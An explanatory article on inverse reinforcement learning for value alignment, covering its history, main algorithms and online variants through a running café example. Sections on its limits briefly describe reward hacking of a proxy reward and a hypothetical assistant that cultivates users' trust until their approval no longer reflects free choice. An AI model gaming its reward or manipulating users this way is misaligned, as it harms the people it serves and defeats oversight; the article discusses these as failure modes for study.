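# Inverse reinforcement learning as a route to value alignment: the basic framework, its online variants and their limits

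## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why might it teach machines human values?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave. IRL represents this goal as a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how desirable it is. The name also covers the methods for solving the problem. Engineers have used these methods to teach a helicopter advanced manoeuvres and to predict the routes of taxi drivers. More ambitiously, some AI researchers have proposed using them to give machines human goals without anyone having to write those goals down.

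### From reward to behaviour and back

A person who walks to the office each morning may stop at a café on the way. The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states (at home, in the open café, outside the closed café, at the office) and actions (head for the café, head for the office). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action; in this example, the café is open four mornings in five. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. The reward function gives the open café 2 points, the office 10 and everything else 0. A discount factor, γ, set here at 0.9, shrinks a reward by a tenth for each step of delay.

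A policy is a rule that says which action the person takes in each state, or with what probability. Its value function gives the total discounted reward that someone following the policy can expect from each state:

V(s₀) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is the starting state, s₁ and s₂ are the states that follow, R is the reward function and E is the average over chance events. Going straight to the office is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going by the café is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 for the coffee plus 0.81 × 10 for reaching the office one step later, a total of 9.54, so the best policy goes by the café.

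Reinforcement learning solves this forward problem, from reward to behaviour, through experience. The system acts, receives rewards and improves its policy, often without knowing the transition probabilities. IRL infers rewards from behaviour. A learner watches the person, whom the literature calls the expert or demonstrator, turn off towards the café morning after morning. It knows the map and the opening hours, and has to find rewards that would make the detour the best choice. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) formally defines the input as an MDP without its reward function, together with recorded sequences of states and actions. The output is the reward function that best explains those sequences.

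In the café example, suppose coffee has an unknown reward c and the office an unknown reward w. The detour is optimal whenever 0.72c + 0.81w is at least 0.9w, or equivalently, whenever c is at least an eighth of w. The learner can infer only this inequality from the observation. The true rewards satisfy it, but so do c = 9 and w = 10, and c = w = 0. So do c = 0 and w = −10, the rewards of someone who is indifferent to coffee and wants to delay arriving at work.

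### Where the idea came from

Control engineers studied this problem first. They minimise a cost where reinforcement learning maximises a reward, and they call a policy a control law. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and looked for the criterion that leads to it, solving some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, looked for every cost that makes a given control law optimal. For linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable, he showed that a stable law is optimal for some such cost exactly when its "return difference" has an absolute value of at least one at all frequencies. This roughly means that feedback reduces the effect of variations in the components.

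The problem became known as inverse optimal control, but the term's meaning has since shifted. Arora and Doshi apply it to methods that learn the control law and need not recover any hidden reward. IRL addresses Kalman's original question, which was about the cost itself.

Engineers soon applied this idea to people. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, assumed that a human operator tracking a signal by hand is optimising something, and tried to compute what it was. They did this partly because nobody could say in advance what "optimal" should mean, and designers were trying one performance index after another until the resulting system looked good. They worked backwards from published mathematical models of human operators to the weights that each operator would have to place on different kinds of error.

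The attempt went badly. There were too few equations to determine all the weights, so the researchers set the weight on control effort to one, dropped the cross terms and ignored the operator's reaction delay. Some of the remaining weights still came out negative, which would mean the operator preferred larger errors, and they found little consistency across conditions. They called the data inconclusive, with generally one subject per condition, so the failure is weak evidence about people. They also noted that any control system, even an unstable one, can be "optimal" if the cost function is chosen freely. They had therefore met the problems of ambiguity, arbitrary normalisation and a doubtful model of the human 33 years before machine learning researchers took up the subject.

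Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998), a three-page abstract for a conference on learning theory. He was interested in computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then presented three algorithms and gave two reasons for studying the problem. The first was scientific, to find out what reward a natural system is optimising, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) cite the paper's examples of foraging bees and singing birds. The second was practical, to let a machine learn a skill from an expert.

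The practical motive led to the early successes. In the helicopter work that Arora and Doshi describe, IRL recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, and reinforcement learning then used those preferences to train a remote-controlled helicopter. But Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is acceptable if the goal is to fly a helicopter. It is a warning for anyone who hopes to learn what people value, because good performance on the demonstrated task is weak evidence that the learner has found the right reward.

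### The argument for using it on human values

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system act in accordance with human values. The case for IRL starts from the observation that people are bad at writing down their goals. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. More sensible objectives can fail too. Arora and Doshi consider a car merging onto a motorway that earns a point whenever it brings its speed closer to that of the traffic. The rule covers one part of good merging but omits the distance to the cars in front and behind. A designer can add terms for those distances, but then has to weigh the terms against each other, and still more terms are needed.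 Jordan Alexander, in the 2018 introduction *Learning from humans* in The Gradient, asks readers to decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. For some skills, people can't state the objective at all. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle.

People act on goals they cannot state, so their behaviour is evidence of those goals. A robot that watches someone's mornings should learn how much coffee matters to that person. Russell told Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, that what people ask for is evidence of what they want but does not settle it. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, but a machine that had watched him eat dinner would have had reason to doubt that he wanted this. Such evidence is also plentiful. In his slides *AI: The Story So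 Far*, Russell includes both the vast record of what humans do and the record of what other humans think of it. His later book *Human Compatible* makes this a design principle, quoted in *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible*: "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

A machine might infer a reward rather than copy what people do because the reward function is, in Ng and Russell's words as quoted by The Gradient, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose the café cuts its hours and opens one morning in ten. The detour is now worth 8.28 and the direct route still 9. A machine that had copied the old policy would keep sending the person to the café, which is now usually closed, while one that had learned the rewards would recompute and send them straight to the office. Arora and Doshi, who credit the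 point to Russell's 1998 paper, add that the reward transfers as it is when the environment, actions and goals stay the same, but that someone has to extend it to cover any new states. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention another reason to prefer a reward: the machine may have to outperform the humans it learned from.

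The proposal is that a machine should watch people, infer their reward function and then act to maximise it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, recalled a stronger version on the podcast AXRP (2020). It held that a superintelligent system would look like a maximiser of expected utility, so the only thing left to settle was which utility function it maximised, and IRL was a natural way to supply the right one. Shah said he no longer agreed with this. The proposal does not depend on superintelligence, though. Writing for Edge, Russell also based the case for alignment research on household robots and self-driving cars, which he said will need to share much of the human value system even if nothing smarter is ever built.

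If a robot adopted the reward function of a person who wants coffee, it would try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore give the robot a fixed objective, to maximise reward for the human, and use IRL to estimate that reward. They also argue that a person who is just going about their business is a poor teacher, so they recast the problem as a cooperative game between the person and the robot, now often called an assistance game.

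### Imitation and stated preferences

One close relative of IRL is imitation learning, which in its simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits a policy directly to the recorded actions. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) uses terms from economics to distinguish the two approaches. A cloned policy is descriptive because it captures behaviour as it is, while a model built on a reward is normative because it specifies what behaviour would be optimal.

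The other relative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. As *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) explains, RLHF learns from people's preferences between outputs, whereas IRL learns from demonstrations. People often find it easier to judge an action than to perform it. For example, most people can tell whether a simulated figure is running properly, but almost nobody could specify the sequence of joint movements that would make it run.

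### Four assumptions

The alignment argument depends on each person having a stable reward function. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, denies that people have one, citing the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function puts every outcome on a single scale. If Berlin is right, no such scale represents human values completely, and assuming one is already taking a moral position. Philosophers dispute Berlin's thesis, and a single scale may work well enough for parking a car, but it is a much bolder assumption for human values as a whole. Russell's own slides describe humans as inconsistent, weak-willed and heterogeneous, which is hard to reconcile with one fixed reward function per person, let alone one for everybody.

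IRL also requires that behaviour reveal the reward. The café inequality shows how little can be inferred from a single habit, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the ambiguity as fundamental because many reward functions are typically compatible with the same policy. Spizzirri goes further, objecting that someone may choose one option over another out of deep commitment, on a whim, to fit in or because they misread the choice, and the recorded data would be the same. Even a reward that predicts behaviour well may leave the values behind it unclear. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that learned rewards generally have no explicit link to particular human values or ethical principles. Someone must also separate the agent and its actions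 from everything else in view before inference starts. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) cites this dependence on prepared data as a reason IRL cannot be a complete alignment strategy by itself.

The learner also needs a model of how people choose, because no method can infer rewards from actions without one. Skalse and Abate stress that the true relation between human preferences and human behaviour is very complex. Classical IRL assumes that people act optimally, which Shah called "clearly false". A common relaxation treats people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so worse mistakes are rarer. This allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. Suppose the walker values the office at 10 and coffee at only 1.1, and wrongly believes that the café is always open. The detour then seems to be worth 9.09, so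 the walker takes it. A learner that knows the real opening hours, and assumes the walker knows them too, will conclude that coffee is worth at least 1.25. That rules out the true value of 1.1, and watching more mornings will not correct the error.

Finally, the inferred reward must be safe to optimise in settings the learner never saw. Suppose the learner settles on c = 9 when the truth is 2, since both values fit the record. The nearby café then closes for good, and the next one, always open, is four steps from home, with the office one step beyond. The learned reward values the long route at 11.8 and the direct route at 9, so the machine takes the person the long way, although the true reward values that route at only 7.2. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) proves a general result of this kind. A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward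 but lowers the true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, every non-trivial pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. The definition is strict, since one such change of policy is enough, and the theorem leaves open whether a given training process would ever find it.

Spizzirri adds that a capable system may itself create the unfamiliar setting. For example, an assistant might learn to obtain consent, understood as explicit approval, and then become so trusted a companion that its users approve things they would otherwise have refused. Explicit approval would then no longer distinguish choices users made freely from those the assistant had cultivated. The argument applies to values that are learned once and then frozen, which Spizzirri accepts are often adequate for a bounded tool under outside monitoring.

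## How does an algorithm get from behaviour to a reward function?

The inequality for the walk to the office came from comparing two complete routes by hand. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* showed that, for any task with a finite number of states, a reward function makes the observed policy optimal exactly when it satisfies a certain list of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. There are always many reward functions that satisfy the inequalities, and the main families of IRL methods differ in how they choose among them and in whether they allow for mistakes by the demonstrator.

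### From optimal behaviour to inequalities

Suppose the learner knows which action the demonstrator takes in every state. It can then relabel the actions in each state so that the demonstrator's action is always a₁. If the reward depends only on the state and there are n states, the unknown reward is a column of n numbers, R. Row s of the transition matrix P_a1 gives the probability of landing in each state after taking a₁ in state s. P_a is the corresponding matrix for another action a, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column of numbers unchanged.

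The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the demonstrator goes next. For all states at once, this is

V = R + γP_a1 V

and solving for V gives

V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. It equals the infinite sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, whose terms give the probability that the demonstrator is in each state now, after one step, after two steps and so on, with later steps weighted less.

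A policy is optimal exactly when nobody could gain by departing from it for one step and then going back to it. In state s, the demonstrator's action is worth R(s) plus γ times the average value of the next state under P_a1. The alternative is worth R(s) plus γ times the average under P_a. R(s) appears on both sides and cancels, and so does γ. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes what is left as P_a1 V ≥ P_a V. Putting in the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

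(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every other action a

Read from the right, this turns rewards into long-run values and then compares the values that the two actions lead to. The "≥ 0" applies to each row separately, so a task with n states and k actions has n(k − 1) inequalities. They are linear because the learner only multiplies the unknown rewards by known numbers. These numbers include the transition probabilities for actions the demonstrator never takes, so the learner has to know what would have happened if the demonstrator had taken them. This is easy to know in a board game and much harder in somebody's life.

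A smaller version of the café example shows the condition at work. There are two places, home and the café. From either one, a person can choose either place next and always gets there. The discount factor is 0.9, and the person always chooses the café. Staying at the café for ever is worth r_café × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10 r_café. Being at home is worth r_home + 9 r_café, because the person leaves for the café straight away. The difference between these two values is r_café − r_home, and it is the same wherever the person starts. Both inequalities therefore reduce to

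r_café ≥ r_home

However long the learner watches a person who always goes to the café, it can conclude only that the café's reward is at least as high as the other place's. Any reward function that gives both places the same number, such as zero everywhere, meets this condition. These solutions are degenerate because they make every policy optimal.

In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) studied the case where the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. If some reward makes the demonstrator's policy strictly better than every alternative, a finite number of samples, growing roughly as n² log(nk), is enough to find a reward that works under the true probabilities. If the policy can at best tie with an alternative, even a tiny estimation error can reverse the comparison, and no finite sample gives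 a guarantee. Their bound is very loose. For the two-place example, allowing a 5% chance that the method fails, the formula gives more than 13 million samples, although moves in that example always succeed, so seeing each one once would reveal every transition.

### Picking one reward with a linear program

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred those under which departing from the policy would cost the most. They also preferred simple rewards. Together with the condition, these preferences make a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently:

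maximise Σ_s min_{a ≠ a₁} [(P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R] − λ‖R‖₁

subject to the inequalities above and |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state

P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s. The square bracket is the margin by which the demonstrator's action beats action a, and the minimum gives its margin over the best alternative. The program adds up these minimum margins over all states. Without the bound R_max, scaling up the rewards could make the margins arbitrarily large. The last term is the size penalty, where ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards and λ sets the penalty's weight. As The Gradient explains, such a penalty pushes most rewards to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer states with nonzero rewards.

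In the two-place example the margin is r_café − r_home in both states, so with rewards bounded by 1 the program maximises

2(r_café − r_home) − λ(|r_café| + |r_home|)

Raising the café's reward from zero by one unit adds 2 to the margin and λ to the penalty. Lowering the home reward from zero by one unit does the same. If λ is below 2, both changes improve the objective, so the program pushes the rewards to their limits and returns −1 for home and +1 for the café. If λ is above 2, both changes make the objective worse, so the program returns zero everywhere, the degenerate solution that the margin was supposed to exclude. If λ is exactly 2, any home reward from −1 to 0 combined with any café reward from 0 to +1 is optimal.

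The person's behaviour determined only the sign of the gap. The bound set its size, and the penalty determined whether there was a gap at all. The program also gives home a reward of −1, as if the person disliked being there, but someone who likes home and likes the café a little more would behave the same way. Komanduru and Honorio note that the two preferences were choices made in the original paper to give the problem a unique answer. Their alternative requires every margin to be at least 1 and picks the smallest reward that satisfies this. It excludes the zero reward and gives a gap of exactly 1 in the example, where the older program gave 2 or 0.

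Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on toy problems whose true reward they had set. In the first, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid from the bottom-left square to a reward of 1 in the top-right, and 30% of its moves go in a random direction. The second is the "mountain car", which must reach the top of a hill and loses a point for every step. The car's state is continuous, so the algorithm built the reward from 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped functions of the car's position. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public reimplementation by Shaz-5, reports recovering a close approximation to the true reward on the grid and the general structure of the reward for the car.

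The third problem was a continuous version of the grid, and the learner saw only sampled trajectories, 5,000 for each policy, with 30 steps each. According to the lecture slides *1. Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning 2. Apprenticeship*, the best policy for the learned reward differed from the true best policy in 3% to 10% of cases, yet scored about as well on the true reward. This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The demonstrator was optimal, the true reward was simple, and the chosen building blocks could represent it well.

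### Matching features instead of rewards

With human demonstrators, the learner usually has only recorded trajectories, because nobody can write down a person's complete policy. In Ng and Russell's method for this case, the learner guesses a reward, finds the best policy for it, and adds that policy to a list. It then looks for a new reward under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy on the list, and repeats the process. Parr calls the original version "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step.

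Abbeel and Ng made the loop practical and proved that it works. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s). In driving, φ(s) might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something, and the unknown weights w say how much each of these matters. The value of a policy π then splits into two parts:

value of π = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

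The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature. The learner can estimate the demonstrator's vector, μ_E, by averaging over the recordings. If it finds a policy whose vector lies within ε of μ_E, that policy's value is within ε of the demonstrator's for every weight vector of length at most 1. The true weight vector is one of these, so the learner can match the demonstrator without recovering the reward.

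The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. If this margin is at most ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it runs reinforcement learning with the reward those weights define, adds the resulting policy to the list and repeats. At the end, the designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the learner can mix them. To mix them, it picks a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature vector close to μ_E. The numbers of rounds and demonstrations required for the guarantee depend on the number of features, not the number of states.

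The home-and-café example shows how little this can reveal about the reward. Suppose the person now chooses the café only 90% of the time, from either place, and starts at home. With one feature for each place, the person accumulates 1.9 units of discounted time at home and 8.1 at the café. If the algorithm starts from the policy "always go home", the first round finds weights that favour the café and adds the policy "always go to the café". The second round finds no weights under which the person beats both policies, so the algorithm stops. It returns a policy that tosses a weighted coin once, then goes to the café for ever with probability 0.9 or stays at home for ever with probability 0.1. This policy matches the person's feature expectations exactly but doesn't behave like the person, who varies from day to day. The only non-zero weights that attain the best margin in the last round are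 equal for the two places, so they don't favour the café.

In Abbeel and Ng's first experiment, feature matching approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than copying needed. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 squares into 64 regions and gave a few regions positive rewards. One of the methods they compared with feature matching repeated the expert's action in squares the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. Feature matching needed fewer demonstrations because it had to learn only 64 weights and could then plan a route through squares the expert had never visited.

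Their second experiment used a driving simulator. The learner's car travelled along a highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could move between three lanes or onto the verge on either side. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, which gave 1,200 samples per style. Some styles were deliberately bad, such as "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds for each style, the researchers picked a policy by inspection, and each one visibly reproduced the demonstrated style.

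Two minutes of driving were enough to convey a style. In the "nice" style, which avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the teacher spent 59.8% of the discounted time in that lane and the learned policy 60.4%. The learned weights were negative for collisions and highest for the right lane. For the "nasty" driver, the weight on collisions was strongly positive. The learned policy matched this teacher less closely, spending 32% of the time in the middle lane compared with the teacher's 47%. Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, though their theory does not guarantee this. They could not score the policies against a true reward because nobody had specified one.

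### Maximum entropy

If the person in the example always chooses optimally, each trip to the café implies r_café ≥ r_home. A single trip home implies r_home ≥ r_café, so the two rewards must be equal and the algorithm infers no preference, even if the person chose the café on the other 999 of a thousand mornings. Feature matching can accommodate the one trip home, but many ways of behaving reproduce the same averages, including the coin toss.

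Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among these. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's feature counts, the learner takes the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. This expresses no preference between paths beyond what the feature counts require. When the outcomes of actions are certain, the probability of a path ζ is

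P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

Here f_ζ is the total of each feature along the path ζ, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely. Each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7, so bad choices are possible but rare.

The learner then looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. It climbs the logarithm of their likelihood, whose slope has a simple form:

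slope = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ

The first term, f̃, is the demonstrator's average feature count, and the second is the count that the current weights predict. Suppose someone makes ten choices between home and the café and picks the café nine times. With both weights at zero, the model predicts five visits to each. Summed over the ten choices, the slope is +4 for the café and −4 for home, so the learner raises the café's weight and lowers home's. It stops when the model predicts nine visits to the café and one to home, which happens when the weights differ by ln 9, about 2.20. When the outcomes of actions are certain, every local maximum is also a global maximum, so gradient methods find the best weights.

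The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is infeasible. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the possible endings, computing for each state the total weight of all paths leading on from it. These totals give the probability of each action. A forward pass then computes the expected number of visits to each state under the model, which is all that is needed to calculate the slope.

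They tested their models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. They fitted the records to a road network with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. Each path had 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. They dropped about 30% of the roughly 13,000 trips for being too short, noisy or roundabout. They trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403 trips, giving each model the start and the destination.

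| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-by-action model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum entropy IRL performed best, and the differences were statistically significant. It predicted about six percentage points more of each trip than a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route, and about one point more than the best rival. Excluding the indirect trips probably helped every model that assumes people travel efficiently to a destination. The weights were at least readable, since the researchers could convert them into seconds. For example, each additional road segment was equivalent to 1.4 extra seconds for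 a driver.

Routing later became one of the largest practical uses of IRL. In 2023, Barnes and colleagues at Google applied it to route recommendation in Google Maps.

The action-by-action models in the table apply the exponential rule at each junction instead of to whole paths, which can distort the results. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. At the first junction, the model gives each of the two equally good options a probability of one half. The shared road then splits, so its two routes get a quarter each and the third route gets a half, although the driver has no reason to favour it. Maximum entropy applies the rule to whole paths, so it gives each route a third.

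When actions have uncertain outcomes, the 2008 method relies on an approximation that treats chance as having little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy, removes the need for this by letting each choice depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives its choice rule, in which Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s:

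P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ln Σ_a′ exp(Q(s′, a′))]

The logarithm of the sum replaces the value of the best next action, and it grows with the number of good options. In the three-route example (ignoring discounting), the shared road is worth ln 2 more than the other because two routes lead on from it. The driver therefore takes the shared road two-thirds of the time, and each route again has a probability of one third.

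Economists had been using these equations since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. In their account, people always choose the best option, but the value of each option includes a random element that the observer can't see, such as rain or a call from a friend. Kang proves that under standard assumptions the two models predict exactly the same behaviour from the same rewards. A learner that sees the person go home one time in ten therefore can't tell whether those trips were mistakes or had good reasons. This makes no difference for prediction, but it matters for a machine acting on the person's behalf, which should correct mistakes without overriding choices made for good reasons.

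A recent method uses the fact that these models can fit any record in which every action has some chance of occurring. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a learner can fit such behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. In the example, choosing the café gets ln 0.9, about −0.11, and choosing home gets ln 0.1, about −2.30. The paper proves that this reward, though it only restates the frequencies, is enough to rank policies as long as the environment stays the same, but not to predict what the person would want if the environment changed. Many other rewards fit the behaviour equally well, and potential shaping alone, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state, yields endless alternatives. Someone therefore has to add an assumption, for instance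 that doing nothing always has a reward of zero. The learner can then compute the reward in two stages, using ordinary classification to estimate the policy and regression to work out the long-run values.

### A probability for every reward

All of these methods return a single reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argued that there is usually too little information to identify one. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a state where the same action can lead, by chance, to any of three other states. A high reward in any one of the three would explain its behaviour. The learner should therefore assign a probability to every candidate reward function and update these probabilities with each observation.

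This takes two ingredients. The first is a prior, which says how plausible each reward function was before the learner saw anything. The prior might treat all rewards within some limit as equally likely, favour rewards near zero, or expect a few states with high rewards and many with low ones, as in a task with a definite goal. The second is a model of how likely each action is under a given reward, and here Ramachandran and Amir used the Boltzmann rule:

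P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(αQ*(s, a′))

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. The parameter α, often called the rationality, expresses the learner's confidence in the demonstrator. At α = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as α grows, the probability of a mistake approaches zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the probability of all the observed actions under it, and rescales the results so they add up to one.

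Suppose two candidate rewards are equally plausible at the outset. Under the first, the person values the café and home equally, and under the second, the café is worth 2 more. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the chance of choosing the café each time is 50% under the first reward and 86% under the second. After nine trips to the café and one home, the second reward is about 37 times as probable as the first, even though the trip home is evidence against it.

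With many states, the full distribution can't be computed exactly, so the algorithm samples from it. It moves through the space of reward functions in small steps, accepting or rejecting each one so that it spends more time where the probability is higher. Each step requires the optimal policy for the new reward. Since a small change in the reward rarely alters that policy by much, the algorithm adjusts the old policy instead of planning from scratch. A learner that must act can then average the sampled rewards and follow the optimal policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy minimises expected loss, but it may still be terrible if an unlikely reward turns out to be true.

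Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's on random tasks with between 10 and 1,000 states. One of the two deliberately imperfect demonstrators had not finished learning its task, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came substantially closer both to the true rewards and to the best achievable performance, as expected, because Ng and Russell's method assumes a perfect demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the older algorithm is a special case of theirs. When the demonstrator is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy, the older algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards near zero, which corresponds to the size penalty in its linear program.

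### How much does the person prefer the café?

The Boltzmann rule lets the learner estimate the strength of a preference as well as its direction. In the two-place example, choosing the café instead of home is worth 0.9 × (r_café − r_home) more, because the person gets there one step later. The odds of choosing the café are therefore exp(0.9α(r_café − r_home)) to one. If the person goes to the café 90% of the time, the odds are nine to one, and

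r_café − r_home = ln 9 / (0.9α)

With α = 1 the gap is about 2.44, and with α = 2 it is about 1.22. (The maximum-entropy calculation gave 2.20 because it did not discount.) Both answers predict exactly 90%, so observing more mornings would not help the learner choose between them. The record determines only the product of the rationality α and the gap, so the learner cannot distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with mild ones. If the person never goes home, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, and only a prior or a bound keeps the estimate finite. The choice of bound also matters, because the linear program's limit of 1 on each reward allows a gap of at most 2, which would rule out 2.44.

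Researchers usually fix the scale of the reward by convention. Kang sets the weight on entropy to 1, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* treats the scale of the noise as known and absorbs it into the reward. This is harmless when the rewards describe only one person's mornings, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it matters when a machine has to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

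Suppose a second person, sharing a car with the first, chooses home 80% of the time. If α = 1 for both people, the second person's preference for home is ln 4 / 0.9, or about 1.54, and the car goes to the café. If the second person is more erratic, with α = 0.5, the same choices imply a preference of 3.08, and the car should go home. The observed choices are identical in both cases, so the destination depends on the value of α assumed for the second person.

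## How can a reward be learned while the person is still acting?

All the methods so far start from a finished record of behavior. A household assistant never has one, because the person keeps acting and the assistant has to be useful in the meantime. Online IRL updates the reward estimate as evidence arrives, but researchers use "online" for three different situations.

In some online IRL methods, observations of one task arrive one at a time, and the learner revises its estimate of the reward after each action or each trip. This uses less memory and computing time than batch IRL, which fits the whole record at once, but the evidence is the same, so it is still ambiguous which reward explains the behavior.

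Online learning can also mean that tasks arrive one at a time. A person who visits the café on ordinary mornings but skips it before an early meeting reveals more about their preferences than someone who repeats the same walk. Methods for this setting can limit the total reward the learner loses over all the tasks.

Finally, the learner can make its own attempts, with the person stepping in only when an attempt is bad enough. A method of this kind can limit the number of corrections, and so reduce the person's work.

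### One observation at a time

Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the problem into sessions. Each session revises the previous estimate using the observations made since then. For maximum entropy IRL, this update can be exact, because the method needs only the demonstrator's average feature counts. Suppose the learner has seen the person go to the café on nine of ten mornings, and on the eleventh the person stays at home. The new café average is (10 × 0.9 + 0) / 11, or about 0.82, and a batch method would get the same number from all eleven mornings. The learner needs to store only the old average and the number of mornings it covers.

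A simulated robot had to slip past patrolling robots after watching them from a spot that showed only part of their route. The learner used its current estimate of the patrollers' reward to guess what they did out of view, and it kept earlier guesses in its running average even after the estimate had improved. It still learned about as well as the batch version and took much less time, so the robot ran out of time less often and got past the patrol more often.

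Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, keep even less: the current reward parameters θ and the latest observation. The learner uses the Boltzmann rule to predict how likely each action is, watches the action a that the person takes in state s, and adjusts the parameters to make that action more likely. With the rationality set to 1, the update is

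θ_new = θ + η [∇Q(s, a) − Σ_a′ P(a′ | s) ∇Q(s, a′)]

Here ∇Q is the slope of an action's long-run value with respect to the reward parameters, and η is a small step size. The bracket compares the slope for the action the person took with the average slope over the actions the learner expected, so a surprising action changes the reward estimate more.

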